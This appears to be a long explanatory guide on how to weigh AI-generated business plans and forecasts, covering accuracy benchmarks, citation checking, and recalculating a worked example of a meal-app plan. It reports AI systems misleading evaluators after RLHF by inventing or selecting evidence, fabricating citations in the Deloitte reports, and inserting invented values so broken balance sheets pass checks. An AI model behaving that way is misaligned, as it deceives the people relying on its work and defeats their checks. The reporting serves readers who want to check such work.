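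Contradictions also make people more wary. One response from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions appeared in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers and in none of the twelve for right ones. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but most of the wrong answers had explanations without one.

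### What training on approval rewards

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. If raters give higher marks to answers that merely sound well supported, the training will favour such answers, even without any intention by the model to deceive.

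Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, while the share that was correct barely rose. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Their comments showed that the model supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and that the faulty programs passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

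These numbers are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They think these bugs may account for much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, so the remaining doubt is about how strong the effect is under normal training.

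There is other evidence that approval can favour appearance. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a reward based on users' votes on the question site StackExchange led a model to write longer answers of lower quality. This is consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that length affects readers' confidence, though neither result shows how current developers' training affects the dates and costs in a plan.

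### What the cues were once worth

A reader who trusts exact, confident and well-sourced writing is applying a rule that has often worked with people. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. The number of figures gave information about accuracy beyond people's stated confidence. Sah et al. (2013) note that advisers' natural confidence often went with accuracy in several earlier studies, so people who followed confident advisers may have been quite rational. Familiarity can also be a reasonable guide if most of the statements a person hears are true.

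An honest human author usually has to do some research before writing an exact, sourced figure, so such a figure is a reasonable sign that someone checked. To write that 3.1% of restaurants cancel their software each month, according to a survey of 212 owners, a consultant must find the survey and read it. She could make it up, but inventing a convincing source takes some effort, and she would risk her reputation. A language model can produce the sentence just as easily whether or not the survey exists. Readers still assume that someone did the research, because figures like this used to require it.

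Even from a human author, a precise figure was better evidence of how the forecast had been made than of whether it would come true. A consultant who projected revenue of $48,960 had at least built a spreadsheet, and perhaps someone had checked it for mistakes. The exact number was a sign that someone had verified the calculations, but never that anyone had validated the projection against actual results.

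Better models make fewer mistakes, so their fluent sentences are more often true. If 95 of every 100 factual statements from a model are correct, a reader who believes all of them will rarely be wrong, and one who rejects them because they are fluent will lose a lot of accurate information. But fluency can help a reader find the five false statements only if they read worse than the true ones. They may do so if models sound most certain where they are most accurate.

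Some signs do separate right answers from wrong ones. In the responses Kim and colleagues used, contradictions appeared only in explanations for wrong answers. However, the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for those answers, so real mistakes may look different. A newer model's wording might also convey more of its internal confidence than Steyvers and colleagues found. People can test whether its confident sentences deserve more belief by counting how often they prove true. But a test on exam questions would not show whether to trust a forecast of revenue in month 12, because a model may be much better at recalling facts than at predicting what restaurants will buy.

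### Two government reports

In 2025, reports that governments in Australia and Canada had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte turned out to contain false references. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for a review of the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Rudge knew the literature in his field, so he could spot references that would have looked ordinary to other readers.

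The department published Deloitte's corrected version in October. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work, which the first version had not mentioned. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department stated that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, but Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several. This suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source.

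The Canadian report was a health workforce plan of more than 500 pages, for which the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid nearly C$1.6 million. In November, a local news outlet, *The Independent*, reported that at least four of its citations were false. Some named real researchers as authors of papers they had not written. Deloitte admitted less this time, stating that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of research citations but not to write the report. It promised corrections and stood by the recommendations.

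Neither case shows that the recommendations were wrong. A province may be right to pay nurses more to stay even if a paper cited in favour of the policy does not exist. But the false references remove a reason to believe the claims that depended on them, and a careful reader would also check the other references before relying on them. Replacing a false reference with a real one helps only if the new source supports the claim.

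## How accurate AI forecasts are, and for which questions this is known

Exact figures and smooth sentences in an AI-generated plan are weak evidence that its forecasts will come true. A record of past forecasts is much better evidence, and since 2024 several organisations have publicly scored AI forecasts alongside those of skilled people. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions settled within a few months. There is far less evidence about forecasts that run for a year or more, or about the prospects of a single small firm.

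### How live tests work

In a live test, the organisers ask about events that haven't happened yet, so no AI system can have learned the answers in training. They write a rule for settling each question, collect everyone's probabilities before a deadline, and score them when the outcome is known. In tests on past events, the answers can leak. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust papers that use tests on past events to claim that AI beats top human forecasters. Metaculus is a forecasting platform that runs its own live tests.

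The Forecasting Research Institute runs another live test, ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model scored 0.101, while superforecasters, who are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, scored 0.081. The superforecasters' score is about what someone would get by being 91% sure of every answer and right 91% of the time. The model's score is equivalent to doing the same at about 89%.

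### Likely parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

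The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests fail to show a difference in accuracy, but one may still exist.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from public statistics such as economic series and share prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

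However, forecasters receive the current market price with these questions and could score well by copying it. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price. None had demonstrably beaten it, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The owner of the bookkeeping firm has no market price to give an AI system, so these scores may overstate what it could do for her.

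Some AI systems add information that market prices lack. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the market on a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets. Even on those questions, combining its forecasts with the market's gave more accurate forecasts than the market alone.

The human side of the comparison is also out of date. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute estimates statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this "frozen human baseline" can't support a claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the Institute lists the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In the AI systems' favour, a reader of the Institute's earlier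 update pointed out that the median of a crowd is usually more accurate than any one member, so a system that matches the median may well be better than most individual superforecasters.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by paying for new ones. Its *FutureEval* describes a programme that tests major models with a fixed prompt, runs tournaments for forecasting bots, and has professional forecasters with strong records on the platform answer some of the same questions each season.

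Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the comparison worked in early 2026. Ten professionals had three days to forecast each of 99 questions, and the bots could not see their answers. The ten bots on the opposing team had qualified through their scores on other questions, so luck on the shared ones could not have earned them a place. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and compared the two with a head-to-head score:

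$$S = 100 \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

Each $p$ is the probability that a team gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. If the event happens, the bots score −29. If it doesn't, they score +69, because they gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it 20%.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals finished the summer 0.26 points a question ahead (p = 0.935). The last column below converts each average score into the bots' probability for the actual outcome as a share of the professionals' probability:

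| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

Metaculus warns against reading such a result as a tie. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either side. But for public questions settled within a few months, it is reasonable to start by giving a forecast from the best bots about as much weight as one from a team of professionals. A forecast from an average bot deserves less weight, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

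### What a tournament win means

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth. The questions covered subjects such as the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers.

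A tournament win shows that one entrant scored the most points on one set of questions. Someone will win even if all the entrants are equally skilled, and luck matters more when there are more of them. An AI can therefore win without AI in general having caught up with human forecasters. Parity means that two particular forecasters or teams perform equally well on average, but one team's best members can still beat everyone on the other. Four of the ten professionals in the summer FutureEval comparison outscored every bot.

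The Cup also gave points for being close to the right answer for as long as possible, which helps a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The order was still changing near the end. When de Neufville (2026) published the leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* on 20 August, bots were first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in the Cup.

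### From forecasting systems to an ordinary chatbot

Most people who ask for a business plan use a general chatbot, while the systems near the top of these tables are specialised. The winner of the spring bot tournament ran several kinds of research on each question and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which search the news, answer a prompt of about 30 lines five times, and submit a combined forecast. The best of these came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026, so specialised systems now gain more from their extra software than they used to.

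Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a plain model is roughly as accurate as a specialised system built about nine months earlier. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that plain models would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Forecasts also depend on how long the model is set to reason. In spring, the simple bot with GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against the other simple bots when set to reason at length, but 4.6 at its standard setting. The longer setting did better in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may not know which setting it uses, or whether it has searched the news.

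Even the simple bots used a prompt designed for forecasting, with instructions to state how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. A request for a twelve-month plan is mostly a request for a story in which the plan works. The owner would get a better forecast by opening a new conversation and using a prompt like the Metaculus one to ask for the probability of at least 400 paying customers in month 12. She should still trust the answer less than one from a tested system.

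### Thirty crowdfunding ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), describes the live test closest to a business plan. Forecasters predicted which of 30 American technology ventures on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most. The ventures were still raising money and had launched after the models' training ended. The forecasters worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 had written from the campaign pages and which left out the money raised so far.

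Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of ventures twice, once in each order. The researchers ranked the ventures by how many comparisons each one won. They built a second ranking from the choices of 346 managers, who judged three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training, all students or recent graduates, ranked all the ventures on camera without AI or search engines. The researchers deposited all the forecasts in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

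To score each ranking, they calculated its correlation with the final order of funds raised:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ventures and $d_i$ is the difference between venture $i$'s predicted and actual rank. The formula is exact when there are no ties. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average. Two other measures were the number of pairs of ventures in the right order and the money raised by a forecaster's top five picks, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

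| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With 30 ventures, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about six places, and a correlation of 0.45 to about nine. The draft gives the best investor's pairwise accuracy as roughly 60% in its introduction and discussion, but 67% in its results.

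Thirty ventures are too few to measure small differences reliably. The gap between the best model and the best investor narrowly misses the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.063), although the gap between that model and the managers' ranking is clear (p = 0.001). Three recent business students also can't represent investors in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 19 models, which nobody could have known in advance. But the models' average correlation was 0.51, slightly above the best investor's, so the result doesn't depend on one model doing well by chance.

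Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with another 26 ventures, this time without people. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63 and a version of GPT-5 about 0.69. The models' rankings in the two samples correlated only moderately (0.54). Strong results on common benchmarks were also an unreliable guide, since the Claude models did well on those but ranked near the bottom here.

Merging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from Gemini's own 0.74 to 0.67. The only combination of models or people that beat Gemini alone was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, at 0.77, and that gain could be due to chance. Compromising between one's own view and the AI's was a mild form of underreliance here. An investor who ignored the model would have put about 50 more of the 435 pairs in the wrong order.

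This finding is limited because the researchers merged the rankings by formula afterwards, so nobody could question the model's reasoning or add facts it lacked. The combination in *AIA Forecaster* did help, probably because the market prices reflected information that the AI lacked. Everyone in the Kickstarter test read the same 500 words, whereas a real investor could call the founders.

The managers' ranking is also a reason not to dismiss human judgement. It was close to random overall, but the five ventures it ranked highest raised most of the money. Someone choosing five ventures to back would have done far better with the managers' list than with the best investor's. This measure depends heavily on spotting one or two big successes, since one venture raised $481,926, about two fifths of the top five's total.

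### Numerical projections

ForecastBench doesn't test projections such as the owner's $48,960. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that all the benchmark's questions have yes-or-no answers, while most of Good Judgment's clients need a range of possible values.

FutureEval includes questions about quantities, such as the number of cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or the average American petrol price in April. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals on these questions by 3.47 points on average, after losing by 23.2 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus cautions against reading much into this result because there were so few numeric questions. Its software also rejects the worst numeric forecasts, which protects weak bots from their largest errors.

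Plain models did worse in the study of share returns by Chen, Green and colleagues. The models' forecasts followed recent trends too closely, were too optimistic and had ranges that were too narrow. If only six of ten 80% ranges contain the outcome, a reader should widen the next one. Share prices are unusually hard to forecast, and the models in that study are no longer current, so its error rates may not apply to a revenue projection today. But the same three faults would be especially harmful in a growth plan. A model that saw the firm sign up 30 restaurants in its first month and 40 in its second might project 50 for the third, even though the early customers were the owner's friends.

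### Where the record is thin

Nearly all these results cover short periods. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Forecasting gets harder the further ahead the event is. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

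Forecasts about AI itself deserve extra caution, because even experts have underestimated how fast it would progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026 and discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human benchmark by 2028. Five months later, the Institute reported likely parity. The forecast could still prove right, since parity is less than a win, but progress has been faster than it seemed to imply. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close.

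These were human forecasts, and it is unclear whether AI systems predict AI progress any better. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but its comparison between bots and professionals combines them with all the other questions. This uncertainty matters to the bookkeeping firm if its plan assumes that no general chatbot will do a restaurant's accounts for free by month 12.

AI accuracy is hardest to judge on questions about a single private firm. Tournament questions about companies tend to involve firms like Tesla, which publish figures and get plenty of news coverage, so a tournament score doesn't measure how accurate an AI would be about the owner's firm. Bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey named the quality of research as a bottleneck, and no search will find how many restaurants near her are unhappy with their current software. She may know this, so her view could add more here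 than the investors' views did in the Kickstarter test.

### Forecasting an event and vouching for a plan

A good forecasting record covers questions that someone else has chosen and defined, but a plan's author chooses what to predict and may leave out the events most likely to ruin the plan. Suppose a system with an excellent record gives a 70% chance that the firm will have 400 customers in month 12. The owner could reasonably use that figure in her budget, but she couldn't infer from it whether the support team could cope with that many customers. She also couldn't infer whether hiring two people would raise the chance, because the figure doesn't measure the effects of actions she might take.

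The Kickstarter forecasts have the same limits. A model that ranked a venture first was predicting that it would raise more than the other 29. The venture could still miss its funding goal, or raise the money and never deliver the product.

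## Breaking a long plan into claims and checking them

The probabilities in an AI-generated plan cover only the events its author chose to predict, so a reader has to find and check the other claims the result depends on. It helps to work in a fixed order: sort the sentences by kind, trace the facts to their sources, redo the arithmetic, find the claims that matter most to the result, and rewrite the forecasts so that they can be checked against what happens.

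In a second invented example, a founder asks an AI system for a plan to launch a meal-planning app at $18 a month. The plan promises revenue of $432,000 in the first year. The firm will sell an early version from the first day, and subscribers will grow evenly from 0 to 2,000 over the year. The plan also gives probabilities for four milestones:

- The finished product is ready by month 3 (90%).
- Each new subscriber costs less than $40 to acquire (85%).
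- The app has 1,000 subscribers by month 6 (80%).
- Fewer than 5% of subscribers cancel each month (80%).

### Sorting the sentences

The founder begins by marking every sentence that could change his decision as a sourced fact, an assumption, a calculation, a forecast or an action. Each kind needs a different check:

| Sentence in the plan | Kind | What the founder does |
|---|---|---|
| Rival apps charge $15 to $20 a month. | Sourced fact | Looks up the rivals' current prices |
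| Subscribers will grow evenly through the year. | Assumption | Asks what supports it and what happens if it is wrong |
| First-year revenue is 2,000 × $18 × 12 = $432,000. | Calculation | Redoes it |
| There is an 80% chance of 1,000 subscribers by month 6. | Forecast | Writes down how he will settle it |
| Start a referral scheme in month 2. | Action | Checks who will do it and what it costs |

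Many sentences in a plan mix several kinds of claim. "Since 60% of parents plan meals on their phones, a referral scheme will bring in 300 subscribers by month 4" contains a factual claim, an action, a forecast and a claim that the scheme will cause the growth. The founder should split the sentence into separate claims, because a good source for the 60% figure doesn't support the forecast of 300 subscribers.

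The assumption of even growth is also a forecast, although the plan gives no probability for it. The founder should treat any assumption about the future as a forecast if the result depends heavily on it. He can skip sentences such as "Meal planning is an exciting space", because his decision would be the same without them.

### Tracing facts to their source

To trace a fact, the founder opens the cited page, finds the figure, and follows it back to whoever collected the data. He then compares what they measured with what the plan claims. Suppose the plan cites a blog for the claim that subscription services lose 4% of customers a month. The blog took the figure from a survey of business software on annual contracts. The 4% may be accurate, but it is poor evidence of how many parents will cancel a meal app they can leave at any time.

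Checking a citation means confirming that the page supports the claim, because a relevant page often doesn't. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested the citations in research reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

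These figures probably overstate the problem. An AI judge did the scoring, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Their program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so some failures may be sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. Citation accuracy has been higher on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark by Du and colleagues on which it ranged from 78% to 94%. Even at 94%, a plan with fifty cited claims would contain about three that their sources don't support, and the founder would have to open the sources to find them.

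### Redoing the calculations

A calculator confirms that 2,000 × $18 × 12 is $432,000. However, the firm would earn this only if it had 2,000 subscribers from the first day, and the plan has subscribers growing evenly from 0 to 2,000. The average over the year is then 1,000, which gives

$$\frac{0 + 2{,}000}{2} \times \$18 \times 12 = \$216{,}000.$$

The exact figure is $198,000 if the firm bills subscribers at the start of each month and $234,000 if it bills them at the end. No billing date brings the total near $432,000, which is what the firm would earn in its second year if it had 2,000 subscribers throughout.

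The mistake is easy to miss because the price, the number of subscribers and the multiplication are all correct. The founder can find it only by comparing the formula with the growth assumption, which may be twenty pages away. For every total, he should write out the formula and check that each number in it means the same thing as it does elsewhere in the plan.

The marketing budget has a similar fault. The plan allows $80,000, or 2,000 subscribers at $40 each. But if 5% of subscribers cancel each month, about 550 will leave during the year, and the firm must replace them to finish with 2,000. It would need about 2,550 sign-ups, which would cost about $102,000.

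More capable systems make this kind of mistake in much larger calculations. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and human experts to build the same ten financial models in spreadsheets. Finance professionals graded the experts' work at 77% on average, GPT-5.4's at 71% and Opus 4.6's at 62%. The AI systems linked projections to the wrong time periods and typed in numbers instead of formulas. They often made balance sheets balance by inserting implausible, invented values, so a broken model could pass a balance check.

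The founder should therefore ask for a spreadsheet with working formulas, change the price from $18 to $15, and see whether the revenue changes. Some AI-built spreadsheets are still worth keeping. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the human experts on three of the ten tasks, and the graders thought only two of its spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to repair. Grading took a little over two and a half hours per task on average, while the experts needed about 18 hours to build each spreadsheet. Checking a draft can therefore take much less time than building one from scratch, if the draft is sound enough to repair.

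### Choosing what to check first

The founder won't have time to check everything equally well. To see which claims matter most, he changes one at a time to a bad but believable value and recalculates the revenue. The table starts from the corrected $216,000 and a marketing budget of $102,000, and leaves everything else as planned:

| What goes wrong | First-year revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales start three months late, then grow at the planned rate | $121,500 | −$94,500 |
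| Each new subscriber costs $60 to acquire, on the same budget | $144,000 | −$72,000 |
| The firm has to charge $15 a month | $180,000 | −$36,000 |
| 8% of subscribers cancel each month, with sign-ups as planned | About $197,000 | About −$19,000 |
| The national market is half as large as the plan claims | $216,000 | None |

The most damaging error concerns a claim without a probability. The plan gives the finished product a 90% chance of being ready by month 3, but assumes that people will pay for an early version from the first day. The founder can check the size of the national market last because it doesn't affect the calculation, even though it may fill a whole chapter.

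He should also consider how doubtful each claim is and how much work it would take to check. If ten developers have already built and sold similar early versions, he can worry less about the first row, despite its size. He could learn from a small advertising trial within weeks whether a subscriber costs closer to $40 or $60. The cancellation rate has a modest effect on revenue in the first year but would matter more in a five-year plan because the losses build up.

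Several of these things could also go wrong together, because a poor early version could delay sales, raise the cost of finding subscribers and increase cancellations.

### Turning forecasts into testable statements

A forecast is testable if someone who doesn't know what its author had in mind could later decide whether it came true. It needs a quantity, a date, a data source and a resolution criterion, which is the rule for making that decision.

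| Vague sentence | Testable version |
|---|---|
| "The app will quickly gain strong traction with busy families." | "On the last day of month 6, the payment company's report will show at least 1,000 subscribers who have paid $18 for the current month. Free trials and refunded payments do not count. Probability: 80%." |

The testable version is far more useful for judging the plan because it could prove false. The vague sentence could pass as true with 200 enthusiastic subscribers or with 5,000 indifferent ones.

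Even a forecast with a number may need a clearer definition. The plan gives an 85% chance that a new subscriber costs less than $40 to acquire. Suppose the firm spends $54,000 on advertising and $24,000 on a marketer's salary, and gains 1,500 sign-ups. The cost per subscriber is $36 without the salary and $52 with it, so whether the forecast came true depends on a choice that nobody made beforehand. "Product ready" has the same problem, because the developers may call the app ready when it runs, while the founder may call it ready only when customers can pay for it. A simple way to test a definition is to give two people the same invented results and see whether they reach the same verdict.

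The data source needs as much care as the wording. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, describes a system that writes forecasting questions with precise criteria. It drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after filtering out weak questions and duplicates. When an expert later settled 100 of these by hand, three had no valid answer. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two didn't publish the necessary figure. The founder should therefore open the payment company's report now to check that it separates paying subscribers from free trials, and name a second source in case the firm changes payment companies.

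This takes a reasonable amount of effort. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes to settle each question, so checking four milestones would take the founder about an hour.

### Asking for probabilities and ranges

Each important forecast also needs a probability, or a range if it concerns a quantity. For first-year revenue, the founder can ask the AI system for an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that revenue falls below the range and a 10% chance that it falls above.

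The founder should expect the range to be too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked models to estimate quantities and give ranges with a 99% chance of containing the true value. On average, the ranges contained it 65% of the time. The study tested existing quantities, and its models are no longer the newest, so the founder can't use this result to calculate how much to widen a revenue forecast.

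Probabilities from a model can also contradict one another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an experiment with four-option multiple-choice questions, where the models' probabilities for the four answers should have added up to 100%. The totals averaged about 198% to 315%, depending on the method of measurement, when the researchers presented each answer as the model's own, and about 135% to 243% when they presented it as a user's. The founder can run the same test by asking, in separate conversations, for the chance of fewer than 500 subscribers in month 6, of 500 to 999, and of 1,000 or more. If the answers add up to 160%, he shouldn't rely on the 80% in the plan.

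A reported probability may also reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and report their confidence. Each model later either gave its answer to a fictitious user or replied "I don't know". Reported confidence predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The average difference was 0.16 on the discrimination scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5.

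Some gap would appear even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because a model might withdraw every answer below a certain confidence. To rule this out, Kumaran took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed from their reported confidence whatever it shared with their internal probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, with a median score of 0.64 on one confidence scale, but it no longer predicted whether the answer was right (0.49).

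When a model gives a milestone an 80% chance, the figure may partly measure how firmly the model will stick to that milestone if the founder questions it. But reported confidence in the experiment did contain some information about correctness, and the questions were short ones with known answers. Specialised forecasting systems have also done well with reported probabilities in live tests. The founder can record the 80% as a starting point, but he has to compare it with base rates and later score it against the outcome.

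### Why another model's review is weak evidence

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, show how a review can go wrong when people try to save time by asking another AI system whether a whole plan is sound. They gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of a company's customers who stay. In the key cases, three sources roughly agreed and the fourth, an analyst, gave a very different figure. The analyst described the same plausible method with either valid or impossible statistics.

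In one thread, the analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula for the interval around a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a result of 75% in a sample of 2,400 customers, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points on either side, while the analyst claimed 0.03. A margin that narrow would require a sample of about eight million.

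The researchers measured how far each model's own estimate moved towards the analyst's:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's and $c$ is the average of the others. If the others average 82%, the analyst's estimate is 49% and the model's is 60%, the score is 0.67. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 when the analyst's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Across all six models, valid statistics increased the analyst's influence, and impossible ones increased it about 74% as much.

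When asked to review the statistics of the claim alone, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but they also criticised every valid claim. In the full thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of cases, and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. A thirty-page plan is more like the full thread than the isolated claim, because the reviewer has to weigh many statements together.

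Pradhan and Goley then told the models exactly which statistical checks to make. They conclude that this produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. But in their own figures, some models seem to have done somewhat better than that. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid. Specific instructions may therefore help, but the founder would have to know what kind of error to look for. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiment tested how models combine conflicting estimates rather than how they review plans.

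A test of AI grading by Krumdick and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade AI-built financial models, and it consistently gave higher marks than the human experts did. The correlation between its marks and the experts' was 0.20 when it had only a general scoring guide and 0.62 when it had a detailed marking scheme.

A model can still be useful for finding possible errors. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in financial documents, including contradictions between distant paragraphs like the one behind the $432,000. GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning, compared with 44% for human reviewers. But only 28% of the errors it reported in this category were real and correctly classified, compared with 85% for the humans. GPT-4o had generated the planted errors, which may have made them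 easier for it to find. The model is old, and the documents were mostly Chinese, so current systems may do better.

The founder can get the most from a reviewing model by starting a new conversation, giving it one calculation and the assumptions behind it, and asking whether the two are consistent. If it reports that the revenue formula contradicts the growth assumption, he can confirm this himself in a minute. If it finds nothing wrong, he has learned little, because it may have missed an error. Unless the reviewing model brings new evidence, it also has no better basis than the first model for predicting whether 2,000 families will subscribe.

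### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Software can take over part of the tracing. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes a way to check each number in an AI answer against a database before the reader sees it:

1. A retrieval program fetches figures from a trusted database. Each figure comes with an identifier and a record of what it measures, for which place and year.
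2. The language model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag with the matching identifier.
3. A separate program looks up each identifier and compares the number in the answer with the one in the database. The operator decides beforehand whether they must match exactly or may differ by rounding or a small tolerance.
4. The display puts a mark beside each number that passes and a warning beside each one that fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

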